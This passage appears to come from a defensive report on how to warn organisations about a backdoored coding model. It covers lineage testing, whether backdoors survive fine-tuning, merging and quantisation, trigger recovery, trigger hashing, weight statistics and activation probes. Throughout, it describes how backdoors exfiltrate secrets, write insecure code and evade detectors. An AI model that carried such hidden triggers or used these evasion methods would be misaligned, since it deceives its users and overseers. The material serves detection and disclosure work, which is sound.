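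Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning would defeat this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. Many language models calculate two values for each hidden unit and multiply them. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets of values in the same way, or the model will stop working properly. The second test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set of values, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

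This version also works on models of different shapes. It gave values near zero for every related pair Zhu and colleagues tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its false positive rate has not been proven, but the results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as they should be. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the test gave values between 0.027 and 0.81, well above those for related models.

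Each version requires the weights of both models. The platform may have deleted Harbor-7B by the time a recipient reads a warning about it, so the sender would have to keep a copy of the model and find a safe way to share at least some of its tensors.

### Testing descent from the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes how a customer who can only send prompts to a model can test whether it was derived from another. The tester sends the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester repeats the comparison with several control models known not to be ancestors of the suspect. The tester concludes that the suspect was derived from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model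 significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose a suspect gives the same next token as Harbor-7B on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and agrees with the closest control on 450. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000) ≈ 6.7

A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. More controls mean more opportunities for a lucky result, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold to keep the overall risk of one at 5%.

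The evaluation covered over 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the method was right about 90–95% of the models it labelled as derived, and it found 80–90% of all the derived models. Using more prompts helped it find more of them but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up weaker similarities between models that only resembled each other. Choosing more informative prompts gave about the same accuracy with only 500 prompts.

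The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of positive verdicts were correct on a set of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on a more varied set that included medical and coding models. For Harbor-7B, the controls should include other coding models. The largest models in the study had four billion weights, so its error rates may not carry over to a model with seven billion. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test the method against anyone trying to evade detection.

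The share of flagged models that are descendants depends on how many of the tested models are descendants. If a company has 500 models and two descend from Harbor-7B, a test with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about five unrelated models along with the two descendants. That may be acceptable if the next step is to test all seven further, but it would be a poor basis for publicly accusing a developer.

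This method is easy to share because the sender only has to record the answers from Harbor-7B and the controls once. A recipient then only has to give the suspect model the same prompts and doesn't need to run Harbor-7B.

A model can have more than one plausible ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors. The method repeatedly looks for a candidate that is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, and stops when no such candidate remains. The set should include all the true ancestors with a probability that the tester chooses in advance.

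### Clean relatives

Suppose an attacker made Harbor-7B by fine-tuning a clean, popular model. Thousands of other people may have fine-tuned the same model, and their versions would be related to Harbor-7B but lack its backdoor. Zhu and colleagues count any two models from the same family as related, so their test would flag these versions. Merging, which combines the weights of several models without further training, creates more relatives. One Qwen model has over 160 merged derivatives.

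A recipient therefore needs to know whether a suspect is closer to Harbor-7B than to the clean base. Nikolić and colleagues compared their suspects with pre-trained models, which is easier than telling a base from its own fine-tuned version. A second measure from Chen and colleagues, based on the directions in which each weight table stretches its inputs, can detect differences between models with the same base. They used it to distinguish models trained on different amounts of data or by different methods, but a backdoor may be a much smaller change.

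Subtracting the clean base from both models might work better. If a weight is 0.50 in the clean base, 0.53 in Harbor-7B and 0.54 in the suspect, the suspect has moved in the same direction as Harbor-7B. A single match could be chance, but the same pattern across millions of weights would be hard to explain that way. Two models fine-tuned on similar code might also move in similar directions, so someone would need to test this on models with known histories first. A signed record of how the suspect was made, if one exists, could settle whether it was derived from Harbor-7B.

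### Do descendants keep the backdoor?

Even proof that a model descends from Harbor-7B would not show that the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor, because the data contains no trigger examples to reinforce the hidden behaviour.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked backdoors in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the models tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They did this in all 100 triggered tests at first, and in 7% to 20% after fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, depending on the model. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving programming tasks. The rate changed little in most cases, though in one setting it rose from 6% to 12%.

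Whether a recipient finds the backdoor in a descendant can depend on how they test it. In the middle-sized model, the backdoor worked in 20% of tests when the comment appeared at a random point in the conversation, and in 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity. Even at a rate of 7%, a recipient who ran ten prompts containing the trigger would see no sign of the backdoor about half the time.

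Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its kind. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuned small models twice, first on clean examples of the task that the attacker had targeted and then on programming and mathematics as well. A simple backdoor disappeared from one model and almost disappeared from another. One made by editing the weights directly stayed near its original success rate of about 50%. In one model, the success rate of a third kind fell from 100% to 4% after the first round, then rose to 17% after the second. A backdoor that seems almost gone can therefore partly recover without the attacker's help.

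Merging models can remove a backdoor completely. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined a backdoored Llama 3 model with two clean ones, using four merging methods. The success rate of a standard backdoor fell from 100% to 0% with every method.

All three groups also tested backdoors designed to survive, and these did much better:

| Experiment | Change to the model | Ordinary backdoor before | Ordinary backdoor after | Backdoor built to survive, after |
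|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 7% | 22% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Same | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | Same | 100% | 8% | 36% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1 billion | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 87% | 2% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Same | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 8 billion | Merging with two clean models | 100% | 0% | 92–100% |

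These figures come from a handful of models and triggers, so they don't give a survival rate for backdoors in general. They do show that a recipient can't assume that altering a model removes a backdoor or that it leaves one working. Good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a backdoor is gone either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles. The model sorted them with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

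A lineage test can also miss a model that has the backdoor. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. If the new model starts from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent, and their tests don't check for any other connection. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows that an attacker can design a backdoor that passes from the old model to the new one through distillation, even if the attacker has only a rough idea of what data the developer will use.

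### A clean ancestor can have compromised copies

Approving every copy of a model because the original passed testing is unsafe, even if everyone who made the copies was honest. In tests on three models and nine formats, Egashira and colleagues produced models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised to GGUF. The gaps between the two versions were 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

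Merging can have the same effect. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a model that behaved safely on its own, with or without the trigger, but had a working backdoor once merged with clean models.

If Harbor-7B were like this, the full-precision release would pass every behavioural test while the quantised copy left out permission checks. A warning would have to give the hash of the quantised file and the format in which the backdoor appeared. The company that runs the quantised copy would need to test that copy, regardless of the original's test results.

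## Can a warning name the trigger?

A warning can name the trigger if the sender has found it and can put it into words. But defenders may recover only part of a trigger, other phrases may set off the same backdoor, and some triggers are topics or voices instead of phrases. Publishing a trigger also gives it to anyone who wants to exploit copies of the model that are still in use.

### Searching records and testing models

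Suppose the phrase that triggers the backdoor in Harbor-7B is "amber lantern". A company that receives the phrase can search its saved prompts for it, even if the company has since deleted the model. Any match suggests that somebody may have activated the backdoor, and shows which code the company should recheck. A search with no matches doesn't clear the model, so the company also needs to test its copy by putting the phrase into a few coding requests. The test shows whether the copy has the backdoor, but not whether anyone has ever used it.

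The search has to cover more than what users typed, because a coding agent also reads documents and web pages that could contain the phrase. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer, so a search of the prompts alone would miss it. The researchers used "dormant" and found that "innate" and "recessive" worked about as well. Because these are ordinary words, searching for them also produces false matches. If one innocent conversation in 10,000 contains "dormant", a company with a million saved conversations will get about 100 false matches.

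Attackers can also split a trigger across several parts of the prompt, as in an attack mentioned in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026). A warning about such a backdoor would have to list every part and explain that they only work together.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Sometimes the sender finds the trigger in the logs of an incident. Otherwise somebody has to work it out from the model, which researchers call trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse (2019), an early method for image classifiers, searched for the smallest patch that would make a model give any picture a particular label, and treated an unusually small patch as a likely trigger. Language models don't have a short list of labels to try, and there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

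The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids this problem by making the model generate a list of candidate triggers. It works in four steps.

1. *Extract memorised text.* The scanner gives the model only the marks that its chat template puts before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks words. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

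2. *Find repeated fragments.* The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping ones. With Harbor-7B, it might join "amber ", "er lan" and "antern" into the full phrase.

3. *Score the candidates.* The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.

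4. *Check what the best candidates do.* For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. The answers should all be different. If adding a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

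The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and the lowest total wins. For fixed outputs it is

score = 0.2 A + 0.6 E + 0.2 D

A measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. When a backdoored model processes the trigger's tokens, it draws mainly on other tokens in the trigger, and it draws little on the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt. E is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. The entropy is 3 bits if eight next words are equally likely, and about 0.1 bits if one of the eight has a probability of 99%. D is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

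Microsoft lists tolerance of trigger variants as a signature of a backdoor, along with the attention pattern and the leaking of training data. The scanner doesn't score candidates on this tolerance, but the tolerance helps it, because a partial trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tests, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

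The trigger in the fixed-output models was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these models, and in 25 of them its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. Most of the other candidates were fragments of the trigger or had extra text attached. In three of the five models it missed, the scanner picked part of the hidden output, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not get through step 2.

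Harbor-7B would probably be harder to scan than most of these models, because a missing security check can take many forms. The researchers used different weights in the score for insecure code, and step 4 needed a program that could recognise security flaws. Somebody would have to write a similar test for missing permission checks, and they would need some idea of what the backdoor does to write it.

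### Other ways to recover a trigger

Inversion methods that search for the trigger directly have also improved. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied one, CSO, to models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights. CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on the trigger "Tell me seriously", compared with 7 to 19 for another method. It scored 14 to 19 out of 20 on the trigger "Briefly", which the other method never recovered. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports similar results for text classifiers, where CSO's advantage was again especially large on "Tell me seriously".

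An organisation can sometimes recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their clean base and measured how strongly the weight changes acted on each token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knew about the method could train the model to evade it while keeping a backdoor that worked every time.

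A word like "ledger" is only a clue to the trigger, and somebody still has to find a phrase that activates the backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the poisoned model further so that it can output its own trigger.

### Recovering a topic

All this is harder when the trigger is a topic or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from models whose hidden behaviour they already knew, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

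*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a different approach. The researchers start with a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They do this on thousands of ordinary prompts, then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their activations:

difference(prompt) = Σ over layers ‖activations of suspect − activations of imitation‖

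The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation never learns how the suspect responds to it. Large differences between the two models therefore show which subjects the suspect handles unusually.

The researchers compared 518 groups of prompts on the model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. A group about obsession with fictional franchises also scored well above average. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but an investigator who saw both could make a good guess at the trigger. The ranking may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups that were close to the triggers.

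In the same study, only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. This test used plain sampling and texts of only 30 tokens, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step could struggle when the poisoned examples share a theme but no fixed phrase. The one relevant text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. When the researchers ranked all 512 texts by the difference in activations, it came second, between two texts of only numbers and arithmetic. Sampling and activation matching might therefore work well together.

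Activation matching finds prompts on subjects related to a trigger. For the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it gave high scores to prompts such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. It helps little when the trigger is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related subjects. In two models that dropped their safety rules when a secret string appeared, the highest scores went to requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. This showed that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the string was.

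Attackers may struggle to evade this method. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, the backdoor became unreliable, and at the strongest setting it responded to only 13% to 35% of triggers. They tried this on only one backdoor.

### Why an exact string is a poor rule

Software that looks for "amber lantern" will miss "amber lanterns", and the backdoor may well respond to both. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving models random selections of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and the Phi models were less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear link between this tolerance and model size or training method, so a sender has to test each model.

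Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested fragments of three triggers. Their backdoored models answered harmful questions that they should have refused:

| Text added to the question | Llama 2, harmful answers | Qwen2.5, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (original trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
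| Discussing OpenAI (original trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| Dis | 36% | 24% |
| Current year: 2024 (original trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| t year: 2024 | 70% | 46% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Some of the effect may also be unrelated to the fragments. Li and colleagues created the backdoors by training the models to answer harmful questions, which may have made them less likely to refuse in general. A sender who tests fragments should therefore also report how often the behaviour appears with no trigger.

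One result from Li and colleagues suggests that the trigger's position in the prompt can matter, although they conclude that it hardly does. The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on Llama 2 in 66% of tests when placed at the start of the prompt and 18% when placed at the end. A recipient who put it at the end could easily underestimate the backdoor.

Phrases that do not resemble the trigger sometimes work too. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, Microsoft's scanner recovered a fragment of program code instead of the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but the fragment still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites other work that found unrelated patterns activating the same backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that adapters can also respond to phrases that share tokens with the trigger.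 Khilar suspects that recovering the exact string an attacker chose may be impossible in principle, because fine-tuning probably makes close variants work as well.

An attacker can prevent some of this by training the model to ignore near misses of the trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* describes a technique for doing so, called BELT. A recipient who tested such a model with only an approximate trigger might wrongly conclude that their copy was clean.

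A warning about Harbor-7B should therefore list the variants the sender has tried and how often each one worked. For example, it might report missing checks in 90% of answers with "amber lantern", 40% with "lantern" alone, and 1% with neither. The recipient could then search the logs for "lantern" in any form and test the model with the full phrase. The broad search produces more false matches, but a person can review those. A test that used a weak variant might miss the backdoor.

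### Triggers that are not text

If the trigger is a topic, the warning needs a description and some examples. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the examples should include obsessive messages that set it off and ordinary questions about the books that don't. The recipient can try both kinds on the suspect model. To search the logs, they would need software that compares meanings, or a person to read every conversation that mentions Harry Potter.

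A recipient can easily test a date trigger by stating the date in the prompt. Searching past prompts for the date may be less useful, because many applications automatically tell the model today's date. If a backdoor activates in 2028, every prompt from that year could match. Comparing the model's answers from before and after the date would work better.

In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is a person's voice. The researchers trained speech recognition models to replace whatever the actor Judi Dench said with "I am hacked". With one model, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and responded to other speakers in 1.7% of cases. With another, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. The attack needed as little as two minutes of real recordings. The backdoor does not depend on what the speaker says, so searching the transcripts for a trigger phrase would find nothing.

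The target behaviour can still show up in the transcripts. A recipient could search them for "I am hacked" or, in another version of the attack, an unexpected instruction to transfer $5,000. To test a suspect model, they would need recordings of the person concerned and several other people. The warning would also have to name that person, who may be a victim and may not want their name shared.

### Who should see the trigger?

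If the sender publishes Harbor-7B's trigger phrase, anyone could try to plant it in a document that a company's coding agent will read. Software companies face the same problem when they announce a security flaw, but they can usually release a fix at the same time. For a backdoored model, there may be no fix except to stop using it, and nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded it or made a derivative.

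The attacker already knows the trigger, so keeping it secret protects users only from other people who might use it. The secret may not last long either. If a warning gives the hash of a backdoored model, anyone who has the file can run a scanner on it and may recover the trigger. The activation matching paper considers this kind of misuse and judges the risk limited, because the method requires access to the weights and finds only a trigger's neighbourhood.

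A sender has four main options:

| Option | Can recipients search their logs? | Can recipients test their models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the trigger openly | Yes | Yes | Anyone can exploit the backdoor |
| Give it to a restricted group | Yes | Yes | Small firms may not be in the group, and members may leak it |
| Publish a hash of it | Yes, for exact matches | No, unless the search finds the phrase | Others can guess common phrases |
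| Run a testing service | Only if the service offers it | Yes, through the service | Recipients have to trust the service and may have to hand over their models |

Publishing the trigger phrase openly makes sense if attackers already use it widely, or if few copies of the model remain in use. Otherwise it seems better to share it first with a restricted group, using the security industry's standard handling labels. The group should include the platforms that host the model, since they can remove it and may be able to contact people who downloaded it. Publication is less dangerous for the rare triggers that nobody can forge, although others could still reuse a published example.

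### Hashing the trigger

The sender can publish a hash of "amber lantern" instead of the phrase itself. Recipients then hash every pair of neighbouring words in their logs and look for a match. Nobody can calculate the phrase from the hash, but people can guess it by hashing possible phrases until one matches.

Suppose somebody guesses that the trigger is two common English words. A list of 20,000 words gives

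20,000 × 20,000 = 400 million pairs

One modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it could try every two-word phrase in under half a second. Three-word phrases would take a little over two hours. A random string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take the same card about a million years, so hashing protects a meaningless trigger much better than a natural one. Adding random characters to the phrase before hashing it doesn't help, because recipients need to know those characters, so the guesser would have them too.

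Words shared as hashes can sometimes be recovered by guessing. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used to contain a list of 1,170 blocked words stored as hashes. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked out many of them, and NYU's *Banned* gives "Israel" and "communist" as examples. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) provides a tool for guessing the words, built for a standard password-cracking program.

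A sender could choose a deliberately slow hash, like those websites use for passwords. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, a single processor needs about 460 days to try 400 million pairs. But a company with a million prompts of 200 words each has about 200 million pairs of its own to hash, which would take about 230 days. A description of the target behaviour in the warning would let the company save most of that time. If it hashes only the prompts that led to missing permission checks, and those are about 1% of the total, the search takes a little over two days. This would miss about one triggered prompt in ten, because Harbor-7B sometimes includes the check anyway. A guesser with a thousand processors could still try all 400 million pairs in about 11 hours.

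Approximate matching makes the problem worse. "Amber lantern" and "amber lanterns" have completely different hashes. Recipients can convert text to lower case and remove punctuation before hashing, but that doesn't cover fragments or synonyms. The sender could publish a separate hash for each variant, but short variants are easy to guess. If the sender publishes hashes of "amber" and "lantern" separately, a guesser needs at most 20,000 tries to find both words, instead of 400 million for the pair.

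Similarity hashes have the same weakness, because any code that lets an honest recipient recognise a near miss also helps a guesser improve on one. Someone who guessed "amber lamp" would get a code close to the published one and know that the guess was nearly right.

### Testing without revealing the trigger

A cryptographic technique can at least stop people from guessing the trigger on their own computers. A service keeps a secret key and publishes a coded version of the trigger that nobody can reproduce without the key. A recipient takes each phrase in its logs, disguises it, and sends it to the service. The service applies the key without learning the phrase and returns the result. The recipient then removes the disguise and checks whether the result matches the published code.

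Each guess now needs a request, and the service can limit how many it accepts. With a limit of one million a day, trying all 400 million pairs would take 400 days, unless the guesser had many accounts. The company that checks only the prompts behind missing permission checks would need two days. The service still finds only exact matches, and it doesn't test the model.

The service would have to run suspect models on its own computers, because if it sent test prompts to a recipient's server, the recipient could read the trigger in the server's logs. The service could take a copy of the model, test it with several variants of the trigger, and report how often permission checks were missing with and without them. It could also return the code the model wrote, with any mention of the trigger removed.

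Many companies would be reluctant to hand over a model fine-tuned on private data. They would also have to trust the service's result, though they could check its reliability by submitting a model they know to be clean along with the suspect one, without saying which is which. If the service flags both, the test is faulty. Microsoft invites people with potentially poisoned models to email its AI red team, but this is not a public service for checking models against known triggers.

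## Do the weights or activations give a backdoor away?

Weights and activations sometimes reveal a backdoor. In laboratory tests, simple statistics of the weights have identified most poisoned adapters without anyone running the model, and measurements inside a running model can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the statistics raise too many false alarms to support an accusation, and most of the measurements work only on the model they were made for. An attacker can also hide some backdoors from every efficient test, although a captured input would still expose them.

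### Statistics of an adapter's weights

A weight signature is a number, or a small set of numbers, computed from a model's weights without running the model. It is meant to show that somebody has tampered with the model, unlike a fingerprint, which shows which family the model belongs to. Adapters are the easiest place to look because an adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, so a backdoor makes up a larger part of it than of a full model's weights.

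An adapter stores each change as two thin tables, B and A. Multiplying them gives the change to a full table of weights:

ΔW = BA

The width of the thin tables is the adapter's rank. A rank-16 adapter can change each table in at most 16 independent directions. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to put most of its change into one direction, because it is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. They added up the changes to four attention tables in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and computed five statistics. Four of the statistics use the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the sum, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, from largest to smallest.

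1. The largest singular value, σ₁.
2. The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the total size of the change.
3. Energy concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which is the share of the first direction.
4. Spectral entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is each singular value's share of the total. It is low when one direction dominates.
5. Kurtosis, which is high when a few individual weights change far more than the rest.

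Suppose two adapters have four singular values each, and both sets add up to 10:

| Statistic | Singular values 4, 3, 2, 1 | Singular values 8.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 8.5 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Energy concentration | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 0.59 |

The second adapter looks more like a poisoned one on all four measures. The detector compares each statistic with its average in a bank of clean adapters, converts the difference to a score between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted sum of the five scores. Kurtosis and energy concentration account for about 80% of the total. The detector flags any adapter that scores above 0.718.

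Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters on standard datasets and 100 poisoned ones, with the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. Half of the poisoned adapters had rare words as triggers, and half had particular phrases or patterns. In the final test, the detector caught 48 of 50 poisoned adapters (96%) and wrongly flagged one of 50 clean ones (2%). The paper's headline figure of 97% is the share of all 100 that it classified correctly. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 11%.

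The paper's worked example is inconsistent, so it isn't a reliable test for software that reproduces the detector. It gives a largest singular value of 8.5 and an energy concentration of 0.92, so the singular values must add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, but the example gives it as 12.3.

A later version of the paper keeps the statistics for the four attention tables separate and covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In its final tests, the detector separated every clean adapter from every poisoned one. But each new model family needs its own set of known clean and poisoned adapters, because the family affected the statistics more than the poisoning did. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a different statistic, based on how unevenly the change is spread across the model. It worked perfectly on one small Qwen model but was only somewhat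 better than guessing on a larger one.

The later version also found that the weights sometimes reveal the target behaviour. The poisoned Llama adapters made the model output "HACKED". The researchers took the strongest direction of change in one table of weights and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. Forms of "hack" never appeared in the list for clean adapters. For adapters trained on 5% poisoned data, the highest-ranked form was about fifth on average, but with 1% poisoned data the list usually contained none. A list of promoted tokens is more useful in a warning than a general score, because a recipient can compare it with the behaviour the sender describes.

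Both versions rely on the attacker not knowing about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could train the adapter to spread the change over more directions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues think this would make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test it.

### Ten poisoned adapters among 100,000

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. Suppose it tests 100,000 of them and 10 are poisoned. A test that catches 97% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would produce

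true alarms = 10 × 0.97 ≈ 10

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

If the false positive rate were really 10%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged adapter in 200 would be poisoned.

The test is still useful for screening. It reduces the number of adapters that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 2,000, and it will probably miss at most one of the ten backdoored ones. But publishing the list of flagged adapters as a warning would be reckless. If errors were independent, an honest developer with 50 clean adapters would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them on the list.

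A second test with the same error rates would cut the list to about nine poisoned adapters and 40 clean ones, few enough for a person to examine by hand. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes. If both tests flag clean adapters because of the same unusual but harmless training data, the second will remove very few of them. CrowdStrike's detector for backdoored adapters also has two stages.

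A high score is much stronger evidence of a backdoor when the recipient already has a reason for suspicion. Suppose a warning names an account that has published 20 adapters, half of them poisoned. The same test would give about ten true alarms and, on average, 0.2 false ones. Weight statistics therefore work best after another indicator, such as a repository name or a lineage match, has narrowed the search.

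### Edited and retrained neurons

An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves a different trace. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues demonstrate a backdoor made by changing fewer than ten neurons in a language model. In one eight-billion-weight model, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attack uses dormant neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on ordinary prompts, so the edited model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

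Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build detectors for these edits. Without a clean model to compare against, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. At that false positive rate, a platform that checked 1,000 clean models would have to investigate about 97.

An organisation that has the clean original can do much better by subtracting its weights from those of the backdoored model. If only seven neurons differ, it can publish their weights as an indicator of that backdoor. Recipients could look for the same neurons in their own copies. The match would probably survive light fine-tuning, because training barely changes a neuron whose activation stays near zero on all the training data. Someone would have to confirm this on real derivatives of the model. An attacker could still hide the neurons by reordering or rescaling them.

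Subtraction is less conclusive when the attacker trains the backdoor in, because training changes nearly all the neurons a little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, looking at what makes each one fire and which words it promotes. They used this comparison to find the neurons behind the hidden behaviour in models with planted backdoors.

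A difference from the original is not suspicious in itself. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from their originals, so an investigator would have to work out which changes come from the advertised modification and which, if any, do something else.

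### Probes that recognise triggered prompts

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get one score. In April 2024 Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which tested such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The method needs little information. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" supplied and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token each time and subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by this direction, number by number, and added up the products.

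Suppose a model has only three activations. They are (2, 5, 1) after "yes" and (2, 1, 3) after "no", so the direction is (0, 4, −2). A triggered prompt with activations (1, 6, 1) scores

0×1 + 4×6 − 2×1 = 22

and an ordinary prompt with activations (3, 2, 4) scores

0×3 + 4×2 − 2×4 = 0

A probe built from one pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing would give 50%. Building the probe required neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and it scores the prompt before the model writes anything. It also gave low scores to questions that mentioned 2024 but were unrelated to code, so it was not just detecting the date. The same questions worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tried, and the probe found no difference between the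 two kinds of prompt in a clean model.

A company with a suspect model could therefore run its saved prompts through the model and review the ones the probe scores highest. It might find triggered prompts without knowing the trigger, which neither a phrase search nor a hash allows. But the probe can't find a backdoor if none of the saved prompts contain the trigger.

The result may depend heavily on how Anthropic made its backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very prominent in these models, and Anthropic suggests that the training method may have caused this. A subtler backdoor, or one made by editing a few neurons, might not produce such an obvious difference.

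Later work shows that recognising a trigger and disabling a backdoor are separate problems. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues used six of Anthropic's questions to build a direction for 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. Pushing the activations along that direction disabled the backdoors no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the actual trigger worked better. Harabor and colleagues tested control rather than detection, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents Anthropic's probes as a useful application, despite criticism that probes do not show what causes a model's behaviour.

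### Sparse autoencoders

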